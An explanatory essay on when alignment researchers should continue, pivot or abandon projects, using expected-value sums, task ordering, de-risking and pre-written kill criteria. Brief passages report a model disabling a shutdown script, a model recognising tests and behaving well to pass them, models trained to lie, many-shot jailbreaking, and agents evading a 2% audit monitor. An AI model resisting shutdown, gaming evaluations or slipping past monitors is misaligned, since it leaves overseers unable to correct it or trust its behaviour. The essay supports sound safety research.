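# Deciding when to continue, pivot or abandon an alignment research project

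## What is being decided, and why it is hard in alignment research

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find out when they don't. Much of it consists of projects that might not work. A team spends some months on an idea, gets disappointing results, and then has to decide what to do next. It can continue with the same plan. It can pivot, which means changing the method, question or direction while keeping some of the people, tools or findings. Or it can abandon the project and work on something else.

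Continuing, pivoting and abandoning are all choices about future effort. Whether a project was worth starting is a different question from whether it is worth another six months, and the two are easy to confuse. Abandoning a project need not be final. A team that drops an idea because today's models are too weak to test it on can come back to it later.

Researchers have no settled procedure for deciding whether to continue, pivot or abandon a project. Nanda had supervised more than twenty papers when he wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), which still lists when to double down and when to pivot among the open questions of research. He also treats wrong hypotheses, inconclusive experiments and beautiful methods that perform worse than crude ones as a normal part of the work. A failed experiment is therefore a weak reason to stop. A team first has to know what failed, and it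 needs some vocabulary to describe that.

### The parts of a machine-learning experiment

Most of these projects run experiments on language models. A language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. In each training step, the model produces an output, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Training repeats this step a very large number of times. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for a shorter time and on narrower data. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, and safety researchers use it to plant a hidden goal in a model so that colleagues can practise finding it.

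When a trained model reads a piece of text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the model's parameters, activations change with each input.

Hyperparameters are settings a researcher picks before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the model or the number of passes through the data. The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, which determines things like the order of the examples. Two training runs that differ only in their seed can end with noticeably different scores, so one bad run may just be bad luck.

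Suppose a team wants to use a model's internals to tell whether it is lying. The team could collect activations from answers it has labelled honest or dishonest and train a linear probe on them. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and flags the answer as dishonest if the total passes a threshold. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called probes "really simple, really boring" and said that they work. A more ambitious tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a list in which only a few entries are active and then to rebuild the original activations from that list. Researchers hope that each entry stands for a concept. Both tools belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain AI models' behaviour by examining their internals.

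Any method the team builds needs a baseline, a simple existing method that it must beat to be worth having. For lie detection, the baseline might be a second model that reads the answer and judges whether it is a lie. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on planning uncertain projects, warns that complicated methods often do worse than simple ones.

### Implementation, method, direction

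Suppose a lie-detecting probe does no better than the baseline. The fault may lie in the implementation, such as a bug in the code, a badly chosen hyperparameter, or too few examples. It may lie in the method, if the activations do carry a trace of dishonesty but in a form that no linear probe can pick up. Or it may lie in the direction, if models have no stable internal signature of lying to detect. The poor score looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A faulty implementation calls for repairs and more of the same work, a faulty method for a pivot, and a faulty direction for abandoning the project.

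After a failure, people often conclude that they tried an approach and it didn't work. According to *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, they should conclude that they tried perhaps "0.1% of the possible implementations" of it. The number is only illustrative, but if an approach has three steps and ten ways of doing each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, and one attempt tests 0.1% of them. The count falls to 30 only if each step can succeed or fail on its own, and according to the essay, steps usually depend on one another.

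The essay advises asking why the attempt failed rather than trying the other 999 combinations, because a good reason can rule out hundreds of them at once. Its author once spent months on different approaches to a problem before noticing that they were all failing for the same reason, although the data needed to notice this was available after a couple of weeks.

Sometimes a researcher can't tell why an approach hasn't worked. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, builds an economic model of a researcher who doesn't know which approaches are sound or how hard the problem is. A long stretch without success could then mean a bad approach, or a good approach to a hard problem. In this model, the best policy switches between trying new approaches and returning to ones dropped earlier. If the difficulty is known from the start, returning is never worthwhile. So returning to an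 abandoned idea doesn't in itself show that dropping it was a mistake.

### The comparison

*Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2017), a study of internet engineers, gives the stopping rule that researchers abandon a project when the opportunity costs of continuing exceed the expected benefits. Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same time and resources. It exists even when no other project is waiting. *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One* (McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2018) considers a firm whose only alternative is to look for a new project, where the opportunity cost of continuing is the delay to that search.

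For a fixed stretch of time, the value of a project can be written as

net value = p × V − C

where p is the chance that the coming work succeeds, V is what success would be worth, and C is what the work costs in money and computing. The team should continue if this figure is higher for its current project than for the best alternative. The researchers' own time stays out of C. They will spend those months on something in any case, and the value of the alternative is already the price of spending them here.

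In this invented example, two researchers have worked on their lie-detecting probe for ten months. They think six more months would give them a 30% chance of a detector worth 100 points, on whatever scale they like, with computing costs of 5 points. The expected value of continuing is therefore 0.30 × 100 − 5 = 25 points. An unrelated new project would have a 25% chance of an equally valuable result at the same cost, for an expected value of 20 points. They should continue, by a small margin.

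That calculation doesn't include the ten months. If the pair had reached the same position after two months, or after twenty, the comparison would still be 25 against 20. Time already spent is a sunk cost, which people find notoriously hard to ignore.

But suppose that during the ten months the researchers tried the probe on four models and found every time that it detected the topic of the conversation rather than its honesty. They should then lower their 30% estimate, say to 15%, which makes continuing worth 10 points, less than the new project. The ten months also produced a labelled dataset and the code to run tests on it. The pair could use these to pivot to comparing simple lie detectors that need no access to a model's internals. They put the chance of success for this pivot at 35% and the computing at 3 points.

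| Use of the next six months | Chance of success | Value of success | Computing cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, as first estimated | 30% | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| Continue, after the four failures | 15% | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| Start an unrelated project | 25% | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Pivot, reusing data and code | 35% | 100 | 3 | 32 |

The pivot is the best option because it can reuse the data and code from the ten months of work. If these were useless outside the original project, the unrelated project would be better.

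Nobody can reliably tell a 30% chance from a 25% one, so a gap of five points should have little influence on the decision. Projects also rarely take the same amount of time, and a rough fix is to compare their value per month. For example, 20 points in four months is better than 32 points in eight, provided the team has something good to do with the four months it saves.

### Why alignment researchers struggle to fill in the numbers

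Alignment researchers mostly can't measure what they care about in the way an engineer can measure a database's speed, because the systems that worry them most may not exist yet. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team changed course in 2025, acknowledges that researchers can rarely study their real goal directly, since it usually concerns future models that will differ in kind from present ones. They work instead on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. A method then has to work on current models and also carry over to later ones. If it has a 30% chance of the first and, having worked, a 50% chance of the second, its chance of achieving the real goal is 15%. The team can test the 30% estimate, but the 50% is a guess.

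A result's V also depends on when it arrives, because a result loses much of its V if the system it was meant for arrives first. The DeepMind team takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will arrive within two to five years, so it particularly values research that would produce useful results in that time.

Another difficulty is the lack of ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of the right answer in each test case. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack the examples they need, which are ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They think the proposed workarounds are valuable but insufficient on their own. This is a problem for the pair with the probe, because if their detector disagrees with the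 labels, the error may be in the labels.

One of Google DeepMind's own investigations shows how easily that could happen. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems, told it that it would be shut down before finishing them, and gave it access to the script that carried out the shutdown. The model sometimes disabled the script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. When the researchers read its written reasoning, they found confusion between two instructions that it could not both obey, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. A detector trained on the earlier transcripts with the label "misaligned" would have been trained on bad labels.

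A proxy can also fail while its results look excellent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing alignment tests. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers then used steering, which means adding or subtracting a chosen pattern in the activations while the model runs. When they subtracted a pattern associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%, and even that correction was partial. A team whose method had apparently brought misalignment down to zero would have had good reason to continue with it.

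A sound idea can also look hopeless because current models barely show the behaviour it addresses. When the available proxy tasks are this limited, the DeepMind team usually recommends waiting for more capable models. Researchers can easily mistake this reason to postpone a project for a reason to abandon it.

Finally, developers replace models within months, so a ten-month project may finish on a model that few people still use. Some newer models also reason at length before answering, picking each word partly at random, which breaks many standard interpretability techniques. A project's prospects can therefore get worse through no fault of the team's. Other projects can also become more worthwhile, since newer models show behaviours worth studying that older ones didn't.

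### Stopping a good project and continuing a bad one

With estimates this poor, teams will sometimes stop a project that would have succeeded or continue one that won't succeed. INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, a summary of the McCardle paper for general readers, describes the losses as the rewards a team forfeits by giving up too early and the better opportunities it misses by staying too long.

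Researchers see far more of the bad projects that continued than of the good ones that stopped. Continuing a bad project produces more evidence that it is bad, but when a good project stops, nobody learns what further work would have found.

Drug development, where companies drop most candidates along the way, gives some idea of how large the hidden loss could be. Burt, Button and colleagues (2017), in *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development*, simulated 100 candidate treatments, 25 of which really work. Each has to pass a mid-stage trial and then two large late-stage trials. Using figures they considered typical, they assumed that the mid-stage trial detects a working treatment half the time and each late-stage trial nine times in ten. About 10.1 working treatments therefore reach patients (25 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 14.9 are lost, 12.5 of them at the mid-stage trial.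 Of the 75 useless treatments, about four pass the mid-stage trial, and the late-stage trials then reject practically all of those. Burt and colleagues call the burden of losing working treatments "mostly hypothetical" because nobody runs a late-stage trial on a treatment the company has already dropped.

Outside a simulation, researchers have to infer how many projects were wrongly stopped. Ganglmair and colleagues did this for proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. In a 2019 presentation, they reported that teams abandoned about three quarters of projects. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 59% of ideas were good and that two thirds of the good ones were never published, or about 39 good ideas lost per hundred proposals. This estimate depends on the model being right, and no one has identified which good ideas were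 lost.

Wrongly stopping one project can also lead people to stop similar ones. *Drug repurposing*, a systematic review, describes a "class effect" in which bad results for one drug lower managers' opinion of others in the same class. In the terms used above, the managers have mistaken the failure of one method for a failure of the direction.

Bad projects are also harder to detect in alignment research than in drug development. A decisive late trial catches useless treatments, but no such trial exists for a method meant to control AI systems that nobody has built yet, so a bad project can look good for a long time.

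How much a field should spend on not missing good ideas depends on how many of its ideas are good. When Burt and colleagues raised the mid-stage trial's chance of detecting a working treatment from 50% to 80%, the number of treatments reaching patients rose from 10.1 to 16.2 and profits grew by about half, even though the trials cost more. But when they assumed that only 10 of the 100 candidates worked, the better trials paid off only if they were relatively cheap. Nobody knows how many ideas in alignment research are good, so the hidden loss alone doesn't mean that teams should persist more.

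## Testing the likeliest point of failure first

Most projects have several parts that must all work, so a single part that can't work makes the whole project fail. The order of the work determines how much time the team spends before finding this out. If that part comes last in the plan, they finish everything else first.

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), Jacob Steinhardt writes that he used to start with the easiest part of a project and work up to the hardest, where he would hit an obstacle that forced him to scrap the plan. For example, he might spend a while making sure that an algorithm had the statistical properties he wanted, then realise that it wasn't flexible enough for realistic uses. Most of the early work was wasted, because he had to replace the whole plan, not just the hard part.

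Steinhardt advises ordering tasks by how much they reveal, per unit of time, about the project's chances. This can differ from starting with the hardest task, because a task can seem hard either because it is likely to fail or because it takes a long time. He compares a tricky calculation of a familiar kind, which takes a few days and will almost certainly succeed, with a much shorter task that he has never tried before. The calculation may well feel harder, but the short task should come first because if it fails, he never has to do the calculation.

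### Two ways to calculate the order

In Steinhardt's main example, a project needs both an easy task, which takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard task, which takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance of success.

Suppose that researchers learn whether a task has failed only when they reach the end of it. If they start with the easy task, there is a 10% chance that it fails and spares them the 240 minutes of the hard one, which saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average. Starting with the hard task saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes. So the easy task goes first. In general, task A should come before task B if

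(1 − p_A) × t_B > (1 − p_B) × t_A

Dividing both sides by t_A × t_B gives each task its own score, (1 − p)/t, and the task with the higher score goes first.

Applying this time-saved rule to more than two tasks doesn't require comparing every possible order. Steinhardt thought it became unmanageable at that point, since ten tasks can go in over 3.6 million orders. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of research on the order of tests, includes the result that when every test must succeed, it is optimal to start with the one that has the lowest cost divided by chance of failure. With time as the cost, that is the same as sorting by (1 − p)/t from highest to lowest. The result holds for any number of tasks, provided that they succeed or fail independently.

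Often, though, researchers run into the fatal obstacle halfway through a task. Steinhardt's other rule assumes that this is equally likely in every minute of work. If the failure rate is λ per minute, the chance of getting through t minutes without failing is e^(−λt). This has to equal p, so

λ = ln(1/p)/t

where ln is the natural logarithm. The easy task has a rate of ln(1/0.9)/30, or about 0.0035 per minute, and the hard task has a rate of ln(1/0.4)/240, or about 0.0038. Now the hard task goes first. It has moved up because a task that will probably fail will probably do so well before its four hours are over.

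| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Average time saved by doing it first | 24 min | 18 min |
| (1 − p)/t, if failure shows only at the end | 0.0033 | 0.0025 |
| ln(1/p)/t, if failure can show at any moment | 0.0035 | 0.0038 |
| Expected length of project if it goes first, failure at the end | 246 min | 252 min |
| Expected length of project if it goes first, failure at any moment | 169.9 min | 168.5 min |

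The answer depends on an assumption nobody can check, but the last two rows of the table show that choosing the wrong order wastes little time. It wastes six minutes out of about four hours in one case, and less than two minutes out of nearly three hours in the other. Small errors in the estimates can also change the answer. If the easy task had a 95% chance of success instead of 90%, the time-saved rule would also put the hard task first. When two tasks are this close, researchers should pick either one and start.

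The right order is clearer in another of Steinhardt's examples, which compares a 12-hour task with a 90% chance of success to a 2-hour task with a 65% chance. Starting with the short task saves 0.35 × 12 = 4.2 hours on average, while starting with the long one saves 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 hours. The short task's failure rate per hour is about 25 times higher, so even very rough estimates would give the right order.

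The choice between the two formulas matters more for long shots. Their scores differ by a factor of about 1.5 at most when a task has at least a 40% chance of success, but by a factor of more than three when the chance is 5%. A team with an idea that will probably fail should therefore ask when the failure would become visible.

Steinhardt says his numbers are made up and that researchers can't estimate so precisely in practice. He sorts chances of success into rough buckets. Durations are easier to estimate. With practice, his estimates were off by about 30% on average, though occasionally by far more. He recommends breaking work into pieces of 20 minutes to two hours, guessing how long each will take, and logging the actual times.

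Both rules also assume that finished work is worthless if a later task fails, but the pair with the lie-detecting probe could still reuse their dataset and code. If half the work on a task would be useful elsewhere, only the other half is at risk, so the task can reasonably come earlier.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before he adopted the approach, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average. He expects it to at least double other people's productivity, and thinks sorting tasks by failure rate should by itself improve efficiency two- or threefold. This is one researcher's account of his own work, with no comparison group, and he says other changes contributed. In his 12-hour example, the better order cuts the expected length of the project from 13.8 hours to 9.8, a saving of just under 30%, though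 projects with more parts could gain more.

### Monkeys and pedestals

Teller (2016), who runs X, the laboratory for ambitious projects at Google's parent company, gives a catchier version of the advice in *Tackle the Monkey First*. He imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal, and says the team should spend no time thinking about the pedestal. He expects some people to build it first anyway, because their boss will eventually ask for an update and a finished pedestal looks better than a list of reasons why monkeys are hard to teach.

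Teller's real example is Foghorn, a team at X that turned seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. Building the core technology was relatively straightforward. The hardest problem was making the fuel competitive on price, and X would stop investing unless the team could show that this was possible within five years. The team concentrated on that problem and eventually closed its own project.

In alignment research, the easy work that can wait might be polishing a code library, or building a dataset ten times larger than the first test needs. The pair with the lie detector first needed to test whether their probe responded to dishonesty or only to the topic of conversation.

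Teller's advice is right when building the pedestal is certain to succeed, because a task that can't fail scores zero under both of Steinhardt's rules and goes last. But a pedestal that might fail should sometimes come first if the team can test it quickly.

Suppose a team plans to spend 26 weeks on a method for reading a model's plans from its activations, with a 20% chance of success. It also needs the developer's permission to study the model. Asking takes one week, and the team thinks there is a 90% chance the developer will agree. The chance of failure per week is 0.1/1 = 0.10 for the request and 0.8/26 = 0.03 for the research. The failure-rate rule gives the same order, with 0.11 against 0.06. The team should send the request first, even though the developer will probably agree. If failure shows only at the end of each task, this shortens the project by nearly two weeks on average,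 compared with sending it last.

### De-risking

Even after sorting its tasks, that team still has 26 weeks of work that will probably fail. It would do better to look for a test that takes a few days and shows whether the method has any chance. This is de-risking, which means finding out with little effort whether a part of a project can work before doing it in full. Steinhardt recommends de-risking every part as far as possible before starting on the full version.

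De-risking also helps when the order of tasks seems fixed. Researchers can't train a model on a dataset that doesn't exist yet, and building the dataset may be the slower job. Steinhardt suggests downloading a few thousand examples, reading several by hand and calculating some simple statistics before processing the rest. The pair with the lie detector could each label the same 100 answers. If they often disagreed about which ones were lies, they would know not to label 10,000.

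With language models, a useful first test can be a single message to a chatbot. Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, builds on Steinhardt's principle and recommends first trying the version of an idea that takes the least effort. He suggests starting with 10 to 100 messages in an ordinary chat window, changing the instructions whenever the model makes a mistake, then trying prompts with up to ten examples of good answers, and then prompts with as many examples as will fit. If those aren't enough, he suggests best-of-N sampling (generating N answers and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest), followed by fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, is generally his last resort because it takes longer and needs more complicated code.

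Quick tests are often better at showing that something can happen than that it can't. Suppose a team wants to study whether models hide their mistakes when their instructions reward a clean record. Sending a model fifty chat messages might show in an afternoon that it does, and the team would then have a behaviour to study. If the model admitted its mistakes every time, the team would learn less, because different instructions or some fine-tuning might still make it hide them.

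Small tests also miss small effects. Perez suggests cutting a slow test to 1,000 examples, or even 300. When a model gets about half its answers right, a sample of 300 gives a standard error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 20-point improvement but not a 2-point one.

Some alignment researchers spend most of their time on such tests. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez distinguish a "de-risk mode", in which researchers write quick code to answer the most urgent questions, from an "extended project mode" with code reviews and proper testing. Perez is in de-risk mode for about 75% of his work. De-risking many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, took only about 50 lines of code. A mentor commenting on their post said that in mechanistic interpretability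 almost an entire project is often de-risking, because experiments can take minutes or even seconds.

Code written quickly tends to have more bugs, and Hughes and Perez say that rewriting it for a longer project often exposes them. Researchers also have to decide when to build tools that will speed up later experiments. Steinhardt points out that building tools early saves time for longer, but researchers who wait can make tools that fit the work better because they know what they need.

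At the start of a project, there may be no list of tasks to sort. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda encourages researchers to ask often at this stage whether they are "getting enough information per unit time", and to try something different if they haven't learned anything recently.

### Ceilings and baselines

A team can also find out how much a component matters before trying to improve it, by replacing it with a perfect or "cheating" version and measuring how well the whole system performs. Improving the component alone can't raise the system's performance above that level.

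Suppose a team is building a system to catch AI agents that sabotage code. A small model picks out suspicious actions and human reviewers judge them. The system catches 55% of the sabotage that the team has planted, and the team is thinking of spending three months on a better small model. Since the team knows where the sabotage is, it can first send every act of sabotage directly to the reviewers. If the reviewers recognise only 60% of it, even a perfect small model would raise the catch rate by just five percentage points, so the team should work on helping the reviewers instead.

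The same team needs a baseline. If a simple search for dangerous commands catches 52% when it replaces the small model, then the small model's 55% is an improvement of only three points, and the ceiling of 60% leaves little room for more.

*Baselines and Oracles* describes two months its author spent trying to improve a representation, the form in which a model receives information about its task, with no change in performance. The author built an ideal representation by hand and gave it to the model only after those two months. A test like this could come in the first week, because improving the real representation won't help if the ideal one doesn't.

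Steinhardt warns against cheating on a component when the main doubt is whether anyone can build it. If the team with the sabotage detector doubts that any small model can spot sabotage, it should test an actual small model and cheat on the reviewing instead, using its own records in place of the human judgements.

The simplest baseline is guessing. Perez advises checking that a fine-tuned classifier does better than chance on data it hasn't trained on. The usual measure is loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. A lie detector that always answers "50% likely to be a lie" has a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If a trained detector can't get below that, its probabilities are no more useful than a constant guess. Perez also recommends checking accuracy, because loss sometimes gets worse while accuracy improves.

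### Brute force, simulations and counterexamples

When researchers can choose between a slow method that is easy to build and a fast one that is difficult, Steinhardt suggests starting with the slow, brute-force one if its speed won't hold up the early experiments. Researchers can use it to test whether the idea works, and later compare its outputs with those of the fast method to find bugs.

Best-of-N sampling can test the likeliest point of failure in a reinforcement learning experiment. Suppose a team wants to reward a model for admitting its mistakes, using a second model to score its answers. Before training, the team can generate 100 answers to each question and read the highest-scoring ones. If these are full of apologies for mistakes the model never made, the scoring is faulty, and training would have taught the model to make such apologies. Perez recommends this check before any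 reinforcement learning experiment because it needs no training or elaborate code.

In theoretical work, the time-consuming task is often a proof. Steinhardt advises running simulations first to see whether the claim is true. Suppose a team hopes to prove that checking a random 2% of an AI agent's actions will almost always catch sabotage in time. It could simulate an agent that needs 20 harmful actions to do serious damage. The agent would escape detection in about two thirds of the runs (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), so the team would know not to attempt the proof.

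A counterexample can rule out a theorem, or just one way of proving it. If a proof goes from A to B and then from B to C, a counterexample to either step rules out that proof, but A might still imply C. Steinhardt also looks for cases where the same technique would prove something false. If an argument works equally well under a different assumption that makes the conclusion false, the argument must be wrong.

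Suppose theorists want to prove that a model trained to answer truthfully where people can check its answers will also be truthful where they can't. A familiar counterexample is a model that gives whatever answer people would believe. It scores as well in training as a truthful model, but gives false answers whenever people are mistaken. A proof that relied only on training scores would show that this model was truthful too, so no such proof can work. The theorists would need a further assumption, perhaps about how the model arrives at its answers.

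## Stopping conditions written before the work begins

A quick early test saves time only if the team acts on a bad result. There is nearly always something else to try, such as a larger dataset or another of the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation), and each attempt seems to need little work on its own. A kill criterion is a condition, written down in advance with a date, under which a project stops or its team formally reconsiders it.

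Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who advises companies on decisions, popularised the term "kill criteria" in her book *Quit* (2022). In *Grit or Quit?*, a First Round Review interview about the book, she says people assume they will change course if the signs turn bad, but tend to commit more when they do. She recommends choosing a state and a date, and quitting if you haven't reached that state by that date.

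Drug companies did something similar before the book came out. *5 tips for making smart decisions on research projects* (Taylor, 2016), published on Novartis's website, advises teams to agree at the outset on any "go/no go" experiment whose failure would mean moving on. A criterion can also concern events outside the project. One Novartis team wrote into its proposal how news about competitors would affect its decisions, and the company closed the project early once competitors were too far ahead.

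A stopping condition that has only a state and a date leaves open what happens next and who makes it happen. "If the probe clearly isn't working by spring, we'll rethink" is almost useless, because the team can argue about every part of it. A better version is "If the probe beats the baseline by less than two percentage points on 30 April, the group's senior researcher ends work on it." The software company NinjaOne gives one senior technical person the authority to shut a project down, according to LeadDev's *When to kill a software project* (2026). That person asks whether the company would start the project today, knowing what it knows now.

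### Choosing a result that would change the decision

The first step is to write down what success would show. For the pair with the lie-detecting probe, it would show that activations reveal lies a careful reader of the conversation would miss. High accuracy alone wouldn't show that, since the lies might be obvious from the text.

Next they need a test whose result would change their minds. Suppose they start with a 30% chance of ending up with a useful detector. They are considering a control test in which lies and honest answers cover the same topics and follow the same instructions. They think a project that will eventually succeed has an 80% chance of passing, and one that won't has a 30% chance. If the probe fails the test, the chance of a useful detector falls to

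(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 11%

As before, success is worth 100 points and we subtract 5 for computing, so continuing is then worth about 6 points. The unrelated project is worth 20, so they should stop. If the probe passes, the chance of success rises to 53%.

If doomed projects instead passed the test 75% of the time, a failure would lower the chance only to about 25.5%. Continuing would be worth 20.5 points, so the pair would carry on whatever the result. Such a test may be worth running for other reasons, but it can't serve as a kill criterion.

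Accuracy at detecting lies that researchers told a model to tell may be a test of this weak kind. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested two activation probes and a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's words. Their median accuracy was 81–85% on prompted lies, but 50–65% on models trained to lie, where guessing would give 50%.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found another way to pass for the wrong reason. They had models answer questions either as a helpful assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing.) But the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, gave the answer away: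 every lie followed a character prompt and every honest answer an assistant prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44. A team whose criterion was "AUROC above 0.85" would have continued with both.

The pair should choose the baseline as carefully as the measure. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on the reply text alone, then added word probabilities, then the model's internal layers. Access to the first internal layer was crucial, but more access didn't always help with kinds of lie absent from the training data. The pair should therefore compare their probe with classifiers that see only the text or the word probabilities. The probe also needs to beat a judge model that reads the conversation. In the tests by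 Cooney and colleagues, a judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82% on trained lying, partly because the researchers had selected models whose hidden beliefs showed up in that reasoning.

### Imagining that the project has failed

Teams tend to think of more warning signs if they assume that the project has already failed. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise based on this. The leader explains the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down reasons for the failure, including ones they might normally be too polite to mention. They read these out one at a time, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

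In *The premortem*, Collins points out that a 1989 study counted about 30% more reasons for an event when people imagined it had already happened. The study didn't assess the quality of those reasons, so it doesn't support Klein's claim that the exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying them. Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment that Collins describes, in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The experiment didn't test whether such lists lead to better decisions about stopping.

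To turn a possible cause of failure into a criterion, the team asks what early sign that cause would produce. If the pair imagine that their probe has learned to detect topics instead of lies, the early sign is a score near 50% when lies and honest answers cover the same topics. If they imagine that the labels are wrong, the early sign is that they often disagree on the answers they both label.

The team should then record its probabilities, because people easily persuade themselves after a bad result that they expected it. It should also show the criteria to somebody outside the project. Duke recommends a "quitting coach", who has no past effort to justify and may have seen many similar projects. In a specialised field the outsider may know less about the work than the team does, so it helps to ask a narrow question, such as whether a useless method could pass the team's own test.

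### How noise limits the threshold

Suppose the probe gets 83% of 400 test answers right and the baseline gets 80%. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% and 400 answers this is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. If the pair measured the two methods on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

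The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 3-point gap, from −2.5 to 8.5 points. The probe might be worse than the baseline or much better, so if the rule were to continue when the probe is 3 points ahead, the decision would depend mostly on chance.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends giving both methods the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Questions that both methods get right, or both get wrong, then drop out of the comparison. If the probe alone is right on 38 of the 400 questions and the baseline alone on 26, the gap is still 12 answers, or 3 points, but its standard error falls to 2.0. The interval is now −0.9 to 6.9, which is narrower but still includes zero. With 1,600 questions and the same pattern, the standard error halves to 1.0 and the interval is about 1 to 5.

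The number of answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap δ, at the usual 5% false-positive rate, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the difference on a single answer. Here v is about 0.16, so detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,400 answers. With separate samples, the pair would need nearly twice as many for each method.

All this assumes that the answers are independent. Miller analysed a maths test in which each question appears in several languages, and allowing for this almost doubled the standard error. So the pair would learn less from four rewordings of each of 400 questions than from 1,600 different questions. The judge model may also change its verdicts from one run to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing such tests, a model's results can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two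 models. Averaging several runs reduces this noise.

Trying many versions of a method adds another kind of luck. If 20 equally good versions each have an independent error of 2 points, the best will appear 3.7 points better than it is, on average. Versions tested on the same answers share some of their error, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a team can pass a threshold this way without intending to cheat. von Klinski and colleagues avoided the problem for most of their probes by choosing the layer on separate validation data. The pair should do the same, and have their outside reader keep the final test answers until the decision date.

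### A criterion sheet

The pair could have written the following sheet before their ten months began. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | What the pair write down |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a linear probe detect lies better than methods that don't use activations? |
| What success would show | Activations reveal lies that a reader of the conversation would miss |
| Final measure | Accuracy on answers to 1,600 different questions, half of them lies, of kinds absent from the training data |
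| Baseline | The best of a judge model, a text classifier and a word-probability classifier, chosen on validation data |
| Imagined causes of failure | The probe tracks topic or obedience to instructions; the labels are wrong; the baseline improves |
| 29 January: positive control | Reproduce a published probe's AUROC to within 0.02. If this fails, look for bugs and draw no conclusion about lie detection |
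| 26 February: review | If accuracy is below 60% on 400 control answers matched for topic and instructions, meet within a week to choose between new training data, a pivot and stopping |
| 30 April: decision | Lead over the baseline below 2 points: stop work on the probe. From 2 to 5: review. Above 5: continue |
| Outside event | If another group publishes a detector that passes the same tests, review within a week |
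| Probabilities | Pass in February: 45%. Useful detector: 30% now, 53% after a pass, 11% after a failure |
| Who decides | The group's senior researcher, who isn't working on the project |
| Outside reader | A researcher from another group, who keeps the test answers and a dated copy of this sheet |

The January entry follows a precedent. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) first reproduced a published deception probe, with an AUROC of 0.963, to check that its own code worked. This is a positive control, a test case with a known answer that a working method must get right. If the pair can't reproduce a known result, they can't learn anything about their idea from a poor score on their own data.

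The February entry would have exposed the probe's reliance on topic and spared the pair most of the ten months.

The April thresholds allow for noise. With a standard error of 1 point, a probe that is no better than the baseline has about a 2% chance of appearing 2 or more points ahead. A probe that is really 5 points ahead has about a 0.1% chance of appearing less than 2 points ahead. With only 400 answers, those chances would be 16% and 7%. The 5-point figure should be the smallest advantage that would persuade a developer to use the probe.

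### Ending a project or triggering a review

Product on Purpose's *Kill criteria / Tripwires*, an entry in a catalogue of decision methods, distinguishes kill criteria, which end a project, from tripwires, which trigger a review. Kill criteria suit results with only one reasonable interpretation, especially if the team will be tempted to explain them away. Tripwires suit ambiguous results and thresholds that are little more than guesses.

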